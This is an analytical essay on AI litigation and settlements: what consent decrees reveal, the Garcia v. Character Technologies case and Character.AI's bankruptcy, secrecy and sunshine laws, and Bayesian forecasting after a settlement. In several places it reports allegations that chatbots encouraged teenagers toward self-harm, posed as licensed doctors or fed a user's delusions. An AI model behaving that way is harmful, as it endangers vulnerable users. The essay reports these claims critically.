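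Under a 1972 rule that lasted until 2026, the SEC also would not settle a case that imposed a sanction unless the defendant promised not to deny the allegations in public. The SEC said it wanted to avoid the impression that it punishes people for things that never happened. Critics called the rule a gag. Federal appeals courts upheld it in 2021 and 2025, though two judges in another circuit doubted that it was constitutional. Its opponents asked the Supreme Court to hear the question.

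The SEC repealed its "gag rule" on 21 May 2026 and said that it would not enforce defendants' existing promises not to deny its allegations. Bloomberg Law's *SEC 'Gag Rule' Cancelation Removes a Settlement Bargaining Chip* (2026) notes that the agency gave policy reasons and did not address the constitutional issue. One reason was that the promise had almost no force. If a defendant broke it, the SEC could only ask to reopen the case, and the agency knew of no instance in more than fifty years when it had done so. Most federal agencies had no such rule, and Rite Aid, which settled with the FTC, could dispute the allegations as soon as the deal became public.

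Under the old rule, defendants who settled had to agree not to deny the allegations, so their silence was not evidence of whether the allegations were true. Now it may be some evidence that they are. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70 percent of companies that did what the SEC alleges would deny it after settling, and 85 percent of those that did not. A denial would then lower an 80 percent estimate that the allegations are true to 77 percent, while silence would raise it to 89 percent. The real effect of silence is probably smaller, because lawyers also tell innocent clients to keep quiet.

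### Which terms carry information

A ban on some use of AI looks like a severe term, but several of these companies had already stopped or cut back what the order restricted:

| Company | Main restriction | What had already changed |
|---|---|---|
| iTutorGroup | No age screening of applicants | It had stopped hiring tutors in the United States |
| Delphia | No more violations of the law on investment advisers | It had withdrawn its SEC registration two months earlier |
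| Rite Aid | No facial recognition in its stores for five years | The alleged use had ended in 2020 |
| RealPage | No private data from competing landlords in setting rents | It had let customers leave that data out since 2024 |

A company gives up little by agreeing to stop something it no longer does, so its consent is weak evidence that it expected to lose. The Rytr ban applied to a product feature, but a small company could also have accepted that because it was cheaper than a lawsuit.

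Deleting or retraining a model can be much more expensive. Rite Aid had 45 days to destroy the customer photos and any models or algorithms derived from them, and to swear that it had done so. That was probably a small loss for a pharmacy chain that got its facial recognition from outside vendors. The same term would be much stronger evidence that the claims had merit if the company's main asset were the model, because such a company would probably rather go to court unless it feared a worse outcome there.

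Terms that describe a particular product are good evidence of how it works, even if the decree has a no-admission clause. The RealPage decree names three of the company's models and limits the data each may be trained on. It defines a "Sold-out Guardrail", a feature that raises the recommended rent when a floor plan reaches its target occupancy, and bars RealPage from running it on any information except the property's own. It also requires the software's limits on daily rent changes to be the same for increases and decreases. RealPage is unlikely to have agreed to such detailed rules about features its software lacked. The decree is therefore strong evidence of how the software worked, but not of whether it raised rents or broke the law.

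Outside audits and monitors are informative when they examine the AI itself. The independent assessments in the Rite Aid order covered the company's data security, and Rite Aid had to test the accuracy of any future biometric system itself. RealPage's monitor, by contrast, oversees the company's compliance with the whole decree.

Other clauses appear in orders of every kind and reveal almost nothing about a particular case. They include written compliance policies, staff training, record-keeping, annual executive certifications and the no-admission clause. RealPage's duty to cooperate in the suit against the remaining landlords is more informative because it suggests that the Justice Department expects the company's evidence to help prove the government's case.

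## What settlements keep out of the public record

Private parties can negotiate secrecy as well as money. They can keep the settlement amount, the defendant's internal documents and sometimes even the fact that someone complained out of the public record, and settling can leave the legal question without a public answer. The RealPage decree is public, including the names of the software models it restricts, but hardly anyone outside the case has read the agreement that ended Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death.

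### How information disappears

| What disappears | Usual mechanism | What normally stays public |
|---|---|---|
| The amount and other terms | A confidentiality clause in a contract that nobody files | The fact and date of the settlement |
| Internal documents | A protective order, or a judge's order sealing a filing | Whatever a judge quotes or a jury sees |
| The answer to the legal question | Dismissal before judgment, or an order vacating a ruling | The complaint and any earlier rulings |
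| The claim itself | Settlement before filing, or private arbitration | Usually nothing |

A confidentiality clause is a promise between the parties, and no judge has to approve it unless the agreement itself needs approval. For a 2004 report, researchers at the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, searched about 289,000 civil cases and found a sealed settlement agreement in fewer than one in 200. Secret settlements are much more common than that, but parties who never file their agreement with the court don't need a judge to seal it.

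Before trial, each side has to give the other its relevant records, including internal documents. A protective order limits what the recipient may do with them. *Secrecy by Stipulation* (Engstrom, Gelbach and colleagues, 2024) found that federal judges approve nearly all the protective orders that both sides request. A document normally becomes public only when someone files it with a motion or shows it to a jury, so a case that settles early reveals little. Outsiders know what Anthropic's staff wrote to each other about pirate libraries because the authors' lawsuit against the company settled only after two major rulings.

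A settlement usually ends the case before a judge decides the legal question. Parties who settle during an appeal sometimes ask the court to vacate the lower court's ruling, which cancels its legal effect. The Supreme Court held in U.S. Bancorp v. Bonner Mall (1994) that a settlement alone does not ordinarily justify vacating a ruling, because precedents are "not merely the property of private litigants". Trial judges have more freedom to withdraw their own orders.

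A claim can stay out of the public record if the company pays before the family files suit, or if its terms of service send the dispute to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides it and there is no public docket. A Texas mother told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that Character.AI had forced her family into arbitration and relied on terms that capped its liability at $100. The company said it had never offered her $100 or claimed such a limit in her case. California does require arbitration firms to publish basic data on consumer cases, including the company's name and the result.

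### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Garcia, a lawyer, founded a charity that warns families about chatbots, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. Her October 2024 complaint named Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), its two founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet. It alleged wrongful death, product defects, negligence and unfair business practices. Moen reports that the defendants' main argument was that the First Amendment barred every claim.

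The Character.AI family suits in Moen's survey produced only one substantive ruling, Judge Conway's order of 20 May 2025. She dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, and she dismissed Alphabet from the case. The claims about defects in the app survived because they rested on problems such as missing age checks and missing reporting tools, which do not depend on what any character said. She agreed that the company could invoke its users' right to receive information, but she put off deciding whether the chatbot's output was itself speech until the record was fuller.

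That record was never made. On 7 January 2026, less than eight months later, the parties told the court they had agreed in principle to settle, and the case was dismissed with prejudice on 15 October. Three questions went unanswered, and only one was specific to this family.

One question in Garcia's case was whether the app caused the boy's death. Another, which matters to every chatbot developer, was whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. A critic of the suits quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* warned that if the output is not protected, a government could dictate which political views a chatbot may express. Garcia's side argues that a company should not escape the ordinary duty to make a safe product because its product talks.

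Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app, and that investing in a company and selling it services does not amount to helping it do wrong. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Google had agreed a $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI in 2024, which brought the founders and dozens of other staff to Google. Judge Conway let the claims against Google proceed. A verdict might have shown how far a backer of an AI start-up is liable for the start-up's product. The case settled instead, and outsiders don't know whether Google paid all of the settlement, part of it or nothing.

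Even the number of settled suits is unclear. OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* lists Garcia's and four related suits as settled in January 2026, matching CNN's count at the time. Moen counts, from the dockets, Garcia's and three others that ended with prejudice in October, in federal courts in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. Both counts could be right if one of the five suits was still open on 25 October, when Moen checked.

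There may also be more claims than lawsuits. The New York plaintiff's notice described a "global settlement" with "numerous claimants", which could mean only the parents and children in the known suits. It could also include families who never filed, in which case nobody outside the deal knows how many people said the product had harmed them. That number would be useful evidence, because thirty similar, independent complaints are harder to explain away than five.

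### What the bankruptcy opened

A company in bankruptcy has to disclose its finances in public. On 12 October 2026, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11, the form of bankruptcy in which a business keeps running while it reorganizes or sells itself. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) collects figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's sworn declaration. From January to August 2026 the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month on the two combined. Its total monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million, and in August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

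*Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company partly blamed its legal costs but also said the business would have been unsustainable without them. This gives some support to the less flattering reading of the January settlement, that the company had little money for a long fight whatever its chances. According to *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026), the company's banker said litigation and pressure from regulators had put off bidders. A company that needs a buyer will pay to settle even doubtful claims. Neither reason applies to Google, which also settled but could easily have afforded a trial.

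The company's bankruptcy may make more details public. A bankrupt company must list its debts, its recent lawsuits and most sizable payments to creditors in the 90 days before filing, a period that began here on 14 July. A California probate court approved the global settlement in July, so any share the company paid may fall within that period. A payment by Google or an insurer would not appear, and the court can let the company black out details about children. When Bot Mutiny reviewed the filings in mid-October, the company had not yet submitted these lists.

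The bankruptcy has also brought at least one more child to public attention. *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 29 October a minor identified as A.D. filed a statement on the proposed sale through a guardian. People with unpaid claims often have to come forward in a bankruptcy or lose them, which can expose disputes that would otherwise stay private.

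The same process may keep other evidence out of the public record. The company is asking to sell its assets "free and clear" of earlier claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, families who come forward later will mostly have to share the proceeds with other creditors instead of suing the new owner. After an auction at the start of December, the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which bid more than $32 million for the platform, while Disney bid $20 million for a license and some other assets (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December. The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. This protects the children's privacy, but the data includes the conversations that a later family would need to prove its case,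 and the company's announcement does not specify what will happen to it.

### State investigations

A private settlement does not bind a state, and attorneys general can demand a company's records themselves. Several states began investigating Character.AI after Garcia sued, according to the Illinois Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). Kentucky sued the company and its founders on 8 January 2026, the day after the families' settlement notice.

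Some of what the states learned became public in a notice that 40 attorneys general filed in the bankruptcy on 14 October, which Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarizes. According to Kentucky's complaint, which the notice quotes, the service had more than 21.6 million US accounts by March 2025, and more than 2.1 million of them belonged to people who had given an age under 18. The states think that many more children were registered as adults. The account figures come from the company's own records, so it could easily disprove them if they were wrong. They also bear on negligence in every family's case, because a company with two million declared minors on its service can hardly say that it did not expect children there.

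The rest of the notice deserves more caution. The states report only "possible violations", including chatbots that posed as licensed professionals and children's exposure to sexual content and self-harm. They were seeking safety conditions in the sale, and they had failed to reach an agreement with the company before it went bankrupt. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's press release *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) drops the word "possible" in its summary and states that the chatbots had posed as professionals and encouraged children to use illegal drugs. Pennsylvania went beyond a notice in May, when its medical board brought an action over a character that allegedly claimed to be a licensed doctor. A saved conversation can largely prove or disprove that accusation.

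### Court files and company accounts

A judge has to review settlements for children, which creates a court record, but states differ on who may read it. In California, the standard petition lists the total payment, the lawyer's fee and the sum left for the child, and it is public unless a judge finds good reason to seal it. Florida law makes such records confidential from the start. The Garcia family's terms could therefore be secret in one state while another family's are public in another, even if their claims are equally strong.

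A company's accounts can reveal a confidential settlement amount, sometimes before the parties settle. Under American accounting rules, a company must book a loss from a lawsuit once the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. If the company can estimate only a range, and no figure within it is more likely than the others, it books the lowest, so a developer that expects to pay between $40 million and $200 million would book $40 million. Companies must also disclose losses that are reasonably possible but not yet probable, unless they are too small to matter to investors.

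A booked loss is the closest thing to a published forecast by the defendant, but it is a forecast of what the company will pay. A company that has made a serious settlement offer usually has to book at least that amount, even if its lawyers are sure it did nothing wrong. Companies also tend to combine many lawsuits into one figure, because plaintiffs could use separate figures to decide how much to ask for.

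This method works badly for both private start-ups and very large companies. These start-ups rarely publish accounts, so Character.AI's finances were mostly invisible before it failed. A family's settlement is too small to show up in a very large company's accounts. SEC rules generally let a company leave an ordinary damages suit out of its list of legal proceedings if the claim is worth less than 10 percent of the company's current assets, which for Alphabet is more than $10 billion.

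In 2026, Anthropic joined the companies that must publish their accounts. To sell shares to the public, it had to issue a prospectus with audited accounts and a description of any major pending lawsuit, and it now has to report every quarter. The amount of its settlement with the authors was already public. The accounts are more useful for disputes that are still open, such as the music publishers' $3 billion claim, because a sudden increase in the sum set aside for litigation would suggest that the company expects to pay.

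Outsiders can also learn a little from a company's silence. Pieces Technologies made a point of saying that it had paid Texas nothing, and Meta did the same when two teenagers dropped their claims. Companies like to announce that they paid nothing, so a company that declines to discuss the amount has probably paid something. But secrecy doesn't show that the payment was large, because lawyers put confidentiality clauses into settlements of every size, often at the plaintiff's request, and most companies that paid little are also bound to keep quiet.

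### Who gains from secrecy and who pays for it

Daughety and Reinganum's *Hush Money* (1999) examines how secret settlements affect people outside the deal when a defendant has harmed more than one person. The first victim to sue can be paid for her silence as well as her claim, because a later victim who never hears of her case may not realize that he has one.

The earlier table includes a claim with a 30 percent chance of winning $10 million, which settles at $3 million when each side's trial costs are $1 million. Suppose the company has harmed one other person, whose claim would cost it $2 million, with $1.5 million going to him and the rest to lawyers. The chance that he sues is 80 percent if the first settlement is public and 30 percent if it is secret. Secrecy therefore saves the company $1 million on average, which raises the most it would pay the first victim from $4 million to $5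 million. The settlement, midway between that maximum and the least the first victim would accept, rises to $3.5 million.

The first victim and the company each gain $500,000 from the silence. The second victim, who had no say, loses $750,000 on average. An outsider who learned the price and divided it by the amount at stake would estimate the first victim's chance of winning at 35 percent instead of 30, because part of the price was unrelated to her claim.

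Secrecy also lowers what the company pays for causing harm. The two victims cost it $4.6 million with open settlements ($3 million plus 80 percent of $2 million) but $4.1 million with secret ones, so it has less reason to make the product safe. *Secrecy and Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2005) reaches a similar conclusion, finding that a firm that can settle in secret makes less safe products on average than one committed to openness.

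The conclusion can reverse if hush money encourages people to sue. Suppose the first victim has a 60 percent chance of suing when settlements are open and an 80 percent chance when she can also sell her silence, and the second victim has a 30 percent chance of suing if he hears nothing. The company's average cost is then $3 million with open settlements and $3.4 million with secret ones. Few families sued chatbot companies before Garcia's case made the news, so the first suits seem to have mattered a great deal for those that followed. That favors openness at least about the fact of a claim, since the amount matters less to a family trying to work out why a child changed.

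Parties may want secrecy for reasons other than hiding a danger. A defendant may want to protect trade secrets or avoid attracting weak claims. A family may not want strangers to read a dead child's sexual conversations or therapy notes, or to know that it has received money. Several families in these suits used only initials. Garcia chose to be public, but requiring everyone to do so would probably have kept some of the others from suing.

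### Fiss and his critics

The best-known argument against settlement is mainly about consent and the role of courts, not secrecy. *Against Settlement* (1984), by the Yale law professor Owen Fiss, compares settling a civil suit to plea bargaining, in which an accused person pleads guilty in exchange for a lighter sentence. Fiss argued that a poor plaintiff often settles because she cannot wait for the money or afford to litigate, so her consent is not really free. His deeper objection was that judges are public officials whose job is to interpret and apply the law, and a settlement ends the parties' dispute without a judge doing that job.

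McThenia and Shaffer replied in *For Reconciliation* (1985) that Fiss's idea of justice was too narrow, because people can also reach justice by repairing a relationship without a judge. Carrie Menkel-Meadow asked in *Whose Dispute Is It Anyway?* (1995) why the people in a dispute should have to continue it for other people's benefit. David Luban, who was more sympathetic to Fiss, treated precedent as a public good. Everyone can use it, but the two parties bear the cost of producing it, so they produce too little.

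Garcia's case fits some parts of this argument better than others. She had capable lawyers and had already won the most important ruling, so she is not a good example of a plaintiff too weak to resist settling, though more than a year of litigation over a child's death would wear anyone down. The loss to the public is clearer. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) described a wave of suits that was turning judges into makers of safety standards, and the most advanced of those suits settled before the judge could set one.

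But Fiss's critics could fairly say that the loss was smaller than it looks. A verdict in Florida would have bound no other court, and an appeal on the speech question might have taken years. Other families have sued OpenAI and Google over their chatbots, so another judge can still decide the question. The settlement delayed the answer, and the loss would last only if companies kept settling the cases they were most likely to lose, as Galanter expected repeat players to do.

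The settlement may also have provided less protection than a judgment would have. Character.AI has stopped users it identifies as minors from having open-ended chats, but the states point out that the restriction is voluntary and that a purchaser could reverse it. If the families negotiated a binding promise on this point, only the parties and any bidder who had read the terms would know.

### What sunshine laws changed

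Critics of secret settlements often cite Firestone. Its tires came apart on the road, mostly on Ford Explorers, and the company settled a series of lawsuits on confidential terms during the 1990s. It recalled millions of tires in August 2000, after a Houston television station reported the pattern of failures. American regulators eventually linked the tires to more than 270 deaths. In 1991, Arthur Miller, then a Harvard law professor, had argued that such cases prove less than they seem to, because the complaints were public and regulators could have asked questions. But public complaints are useful only if someone reads them and connects them, which took years with Firestone.

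Several states have passed "sunshine" laws that limit secrecy in litigation. Florida's 1990 act bars courts from concealing a "public hazard" and makes private agreements that do so unenforceable. A Texas rule of the same year presumes that court records are open. The presumption also covers some unfiled settlement agreements that concern public health or safety, though the parties can keep the amount secret. The federal court in South Carolina banned sealed settlements in 2002.

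Opponents of the South Carolina rule predicted that defendants would stop settling and trials would overwhelm the courts. Joseph Anderson, the judge who championed the rule, later reported that trials had not increased. His evidence is only suggestive, because trials were becoming rarer nationwide and because the rule covered only agreements filed with the court, so parties could avoid it by not filing.

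California's STAND Act is a better test. Since 2019 it has barred settlements of filed lawsuits over sexual harassment, sexual assault and sex discrimination from hiding the facts behind the claim. The parties may still hide the amount, and the claimant may ask to conceal their identity. *Shedding Light on Secret Settlements*, by Engstrom, Gelbach and colleagues, found little sign of the harm that opponents had predicted, as people went on filing and settling these cases much as before.

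The act does not apply to claims settled before filing. Scott Moss had warned in *Illuminating Secrecy* (2007) that a ban on confidentiality could lead defendants to pay earlier, while they can still buy silence. Court records cannot show how often that happened in California, so the study's encouraging findings apply only to filed cases. Even so, the act separates the facts of a claim from the settlement amount, while most confidentiality clauses hide both. Someone trying to judge whether a chatbot company did what a family says would learn much more from the facts than from the amount, and California's experience suggests that defendants will still pay when they can hide only the amount.

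None of these laws would easily make the Character.AI settlements public. The STAND Act does not cover an ordinary product claim, and the Texas rule governs state courts, but the Texas family sued in federal court. Florida's act looks more promising because it lets news organizations challenge an agreement that hides a public hazard, including a product that has caused injury and is likely to do so again. But a newspaper would have to persuade a judge that the chatbot had injured someone, which the settlement left undecided.

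## How to update a forecast when an AI case settles

Because the terms of most AI settlements stay secret, a forecaster usually has only a headline, the public docket and an opinion formed before the case ended. That is enough for a modest revision using Bayes' rule, in five steps:

1. Choose one question and write it down. It may concern the facts alleged, the law, the next verdict, the next settlement, or whether the company's total payments will pass some figure.
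2. Set a prior, the probability before news of the settlement.
3. Estimate how often a case would end this way if the answer were yes, and how often if it were no. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the likelihood ratio.
4. Multiply the prior odds by that ratio.
5. Check whether the prior already included the events that led to the settlement. If it did, use a ratio closer to 1.

Forecasters are most likely to go wrong if they skip the first step, because one settlement can change the five answers by different amounts. Suppose a company is equally likely to have a settlement rate of 90 percent or 30 percent in injury suits. The chance that its next suit settles is 60 percent. After one settlement, the 90 percent rate is three times as likely as the 30 percent rate, and the chance that the next suit settles rises to 75 percent, although nothing about that plaintiff's case has changed.

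When a case settles, the forecast chance that the plaintiff wins the next verdict may fall. If the company is settling its weak cases, the ones left for juries are those it expects to win. The estimate of how courts will interpret the law should hardly change, since both sides have read the same rulings.

### A family's suit against a chatbot maker

In an invented case, a family says that a chatbot maker designed its product carelessly and that the chatbot caused their son's death. After reading the complaint and the company's answer, a forecaster puts the chance that both claims are true at 40 percent, or odds of 2 to 3. The docket then shows that the family has dropped the suit with prejudice, and nobody mentions money. In the malpractice files, sound claims avoided trial 1.2 times as often as unsound ones. Multiplying 2/3 by 1.2 gives odds of 0.8, or a probability of about 44 percent.

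A week later a newspaper confirms that the company paid. Malpractice insurers paid sound claims out of court 2.7 times as often as unsound ones, so the odds become 2/3 × 2.7 = 1.8, a probability of about 64 percent. The forecaster has to start again from 40 percent rather than 44, because every claim that an insurer paid out of court had also avoided trial, and using both ratios would count the avoided trial twice.

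The result depends heavily on the prior and on the ratio:

| Prior | Ratio of 1.2 | Ratio of 1.6 | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 29% | 33% | 40% |
| 40% | 44% | 52% | 57% | 64% |
| 60% | 64% | 71% | 75% | 80% |

For chatbot companies, a ratio between 1.2 and 2 is more reasonable than the malpractice figure of 2.7, so the payment should raise the estimate from 40 percent to between 44 and 57 percent. But if the company had sent every family the same small offer, and mostly those who doubted their own account had accepted, sound claims might settle only 0.8 times as often as unsound ones, and the estimate would fall to 35 percent.

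Breaking the claim into parts helps. Suppose the 40 percent came from a 60 percent chance that the design was careless and a two-thirds chance that, if so, it caused the death. The company has its own test results, so its decision to pay may be decent evidence of carelessness, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 1.8. That raises the chance of carelessness to 73 percent. But the company knows little about the boy's life outside the chats, so the chance of causation stays at two-thirds, and the estimate for the whole claim rises to only 49 percent. Even proof of carelessness would raise it only to 67 percent.

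A forecaster can test a ratio by working out how the opposite outcome would have changed the estimate. Suppose chatbot companies pay 80 percent of sound claims and 50 percent of unsound ones, which gives the ratio of 1.6 in the table. If the prior probability that a claim is sound is 40 percent, 62 of every 100 such suits end in payment. A payment raises the estimate to 52 percent, and an ending without one lowers it to 21 percent. The average over all 100 suits is still 40 percent, because a forecaster who expected the news to raise the estimate on average should have raised it already. Where most suits end in payment, a payment should therefore move a forecast less than an ending without one.

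The fifth step matters most when damaging evidence came out shortly before the deal. Suppose a court filing that quoted staff emails warning about the design raised the forecaster's estimate from 25 to 40 percent. Emails like those make a company keen to settle whether or not the chatbot caused the death, so it might now pay 90 percent of sound claims and 75 percent of unsound ones. The ratio of those rates falls to 1.2, and the payment raises the estimate only to 44 percent. A forecaster who had missed the emails could reasonably raise their estimate more, because the payment would partly reflect them.

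### Which details should move the estimate most

Five details of a settlement can justify a higher or lower ratio. In rough order of usefulness, they are the stage of the case, the amount, who paid, changes to the product, and what later plaintiffs do. This order is a judgment, since nobody has measured these effects for AI cases.

The first thing to consider is the stage at which the case settled, because it affects how to read everything else. A small payment before the judge has ruled on dismissal probably just saves legal costs. A large payment that early is a bad sign for the defense, since the company may be paying to keep its files from the other side. After the two sides have exchanged documents, the amount is a better guide to the likely verdict because it reflects evidence both have read. Meta's $17 billion deal with the states came even later. According to Law360's *Meta Social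 Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*, a federal judge had mostly denied both sides' requests for judgment without a trial and set the case for trial in August. Scripps News reported that Meta settled days after that trial began, when both sides already knew what was in the documents. A payment soon after class certification deserves less weight, because certification also puts pressure on defendants with good cases.

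The settlement amount is useful only when compared with what the company could realistically have lost, and the plaintiff's demand is a poor measure of that. The Los Angeles jury in K.G.M.'s case awarded $6 million against Meta and Google together. Suppose a company facing a similar claim expects a $6 million verdict if it loses and $2 million in trial costs either way. A $1.5 million settlement is consistent with any chance of losing, even zero. A $5 million settlement makes sense only if the company put its chance of losing at 50 percent or more, or feared something besides the verdict, such as bad publicity.

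A settlement payment is stronger evidence that a claim has merit if the defendant could easily have afforded a trial than if it was running out of money. Google's participation in the Character.AI settlement is therefore stronger evidence than the start-up's.

Product changes rank fourth. Redesigning a chatbot after a suit shows that a safer version was possible, which injured people often have to prove. But the redesign is weak evidence of fault, because companies also change products to satisfy regulators, journalists or parents. A change that drives users away, or that engineers had asked for before anyone sued, is more informative than a new warning banner.

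New plaintiffs seldom come forward without knowing of the others, which makes them weaker evidence. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025) counted 13 product-liability suits against AI companies by 7 November 2025, five of them against Character.AI and Google and eight against OpenAI. Seven of the eight against OpenAI were filed on 6 November. That jump from six suits to thirteen reflects lawyers' preparation and is weak evidence of how many people a chatbot has hurt. Details that appear in several complaints are stronger evidence if they also appear in the chats themselves, and not only in the lawyers' descriptions.

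### Why one deal counts as about one observation

Character.AI and Google settled with several families at once, five by CNN's count. These settlements are closer to one piece of evidence than five, because the companies made one decision to pay. If publicity or a shortage of money drove that decision, it drove all five payments. For someone with a 40 percent prior (odds of 2/3) that the chatbot's design was careless, applying a likelihood ratio of 1.6 once gives 52 percent. Applying it five times, once for each family, gives odds of about 7, or 87 percent, which is much further from the right answer.

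A formula that statisticians use for survey samples gives a rough idea of the adjustment:

effective number of observations = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of settlements and r is the correlation between their causes, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Twelve settlements count as about 1.1 independent observations if r is 0.9 and about 1.8 if r is 0.5, so even a moderate correlation removes most of the apparent evidence.

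The ChatGPT injury suits overlap heavily. In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) put twelve of them, from four California counties, into one proceeding. The plaintiffs who petitioned for this said their suits involved the same defendants and the same version of ChatGPT, and they expected OpenAI to raise the same defenses in all of them. The petition lists their lawyers as the Lanier Law Firm, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project. The last two also brought Garcia's suit against Character.AI. OpenAI supported the petition. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, and one other plaintiff opposed it.

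A group settlement is even weaker evidence about any one member's claim. Suppose a company pays all twelve families in one agreement, although only five have sound claims. Sound and unsound claims have settled at the same rate, so the payment should not change the estimate for any one family. Each family's share of the money could change it if an independent person set the shares case by case, but the public rarely sees how the money is divided. People with strong cases often dislike pooling for this reason, and it may be part of why the Raine family resisted pooling.

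Settlements should count as separate evidence when different lawyers negotiate them at different times over different facts, especially if a different company pays. Meta's two deals with the Los Angeles teenagers came about a week apart, under the threat of the same trial, so together they should count as slightly more than one observation but well short of two.

### What a settlement by OpenAI would and would not show

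*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists thirteen new complaints filed against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October 2026. Eight state attorneys general sued, four individuals or families sued in San Francisco, and a mother and her two children brought a proposed class action over the collection of children's data. Florida had sued in June.

The parties in the injury suits disagree most over cause. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports OpenAI's defense to the Raine family's suit, which is that the chatbot had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family of 15-year-old Mathias Habib, says that he had no history of mental illness and that police found no family or emotional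 cause for his death. A settlement covering both families would not show whether either account is true. John Wihbey, a media professor quoted in Northeastern University's *Can an AI chatbot be held liable in cases of death?* (2026), doubts that causation will be easy to prove in any of these cases.

OpenAI also has reasons to pay that don't depend on these facts. *For All Issues So Triable*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, found the allegations in the Raine complaint damaging but noted that OpenAI had not yet told its side. It suggested that OpenAI would be lucky to settle, because a verdict could set a precedent for the whole industry. In May 2026, JBizNews' *Musk Insists Sam Altman 'Stole A Charity'* described an OpenAI public offering as one of the most anticipated in years, and a company preparing to list has reason to resolve lawsuits. These motives would apply to a weak claim as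 well as a strong one, so they are a reason to use a ratio near the bottom of the 1.2 to 2 range.

Timing is another reason for caution. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August 2026. A global settlement in the following months would therefore come early, when only its size could show whether the company was avoiding legal bills or was worried about what was in its own files.

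The chat records bear directly on whether the chatbot encouraged the boy, so they would be better evidence than the payment, which would also reflect half a dozen other questions. OpenAI (2025) stated that it had submitted the Raine transcripts under seal, that the family wanted only some of them kept secret, and that it would follow the court's decision on what to make public. A forecaster who has access to the transcripts should read them carefully.

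A settlement in the San Francisco proceeding would also leave the legal questions open, though other courts could still answer them. Courthouse News reports that Judge Seeborg declined to pause a federal suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, which says ChatGPT fed his delusions, in favor of an overlapping state case. In Florida, OpenAI is asking another federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Other claimants would learn more about the law from a ruling on that argument than from any payment.

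According to Bernard and Hendrix, the state suits mainly charge that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were not. The suits also charge that it collected children's data without proper consent, and Iowa adds a count over the testing of autonomous agents. A state suing over false safety claims does not normally have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, so a settlement would be some evidence that OpenAI had exaggerated its product's safety but almost no evidence about Raine or Habib.

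The eight complaints share the same counsel and contain long identical passages, so eight settlements on the same terms would provide about as much evidence as one. A settlement of Florida's suit, which was filed four months earlier, would add a little more if Florida negotiated alone. Bernard and Hendrix suggest that Meta's settlement in August encouraged attorneys general to take on more technology companies, so the number of states suing is partly a response to that settlement. Someone who raised their estimate of the social-media claims because of Meta's $17 billion should not also raise their estimate of the OpenAI claims merely because more states filed.

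### Forecasting questions about AI lawsuits

Lawsuit forecasts on prediction websites are hard to use as priors because the questions count settlements in incompatible ways. Three examples come from Manifold, where people bet play money. *Will the New York Times win a case against OpenAI/Microsoft* counts a settlement as a win for the newspaper, which sued both companies over copyright in 2023, if the companies concede the claims. Another question, on whether the Times will get at least $1 billion, counts a settlement for a completely undisclosed amount as No. *Will an AI provider be sued* requires a case to have some merit and accepts a settlement as one way of showing it, though a forecaster should be testing that inference.

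The wording can matter more than anyone's view of the case. On Metaculus, which pools forecasts without bets, Metaculus' *What will be the outcome of the New York Times' copyright lawsuit* had 32 forecasters at one point. They put a settlement at 51 percent, a win for OpenAI and Microsoft at 27 percent, a win for the Times at 15 percent across two sizes of award, and other outcomes at 5 percent. The same beliefs would produce three very different prices for "the Times wins":

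| How the question treats a settlement | Price of "the Times wins" |
|---|---|
| As a win for the Times | 66% |
| As cancelling the question | 32% |
| As a failure to win | 15% |

Solflare's contract *New York Times wins OpenAI lawsuit?* is an example of the strictest wording. It pays out if the court finds OpenAI liable, and it traded at 61 percent, compared with the 15 percent from the Metaculus forecasters. The gap could reflect news between the two dates, thin trading, or buyers who had not read the rule. The case was still undecided in September 2026, when the parties argued for judgment without a trial, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026).

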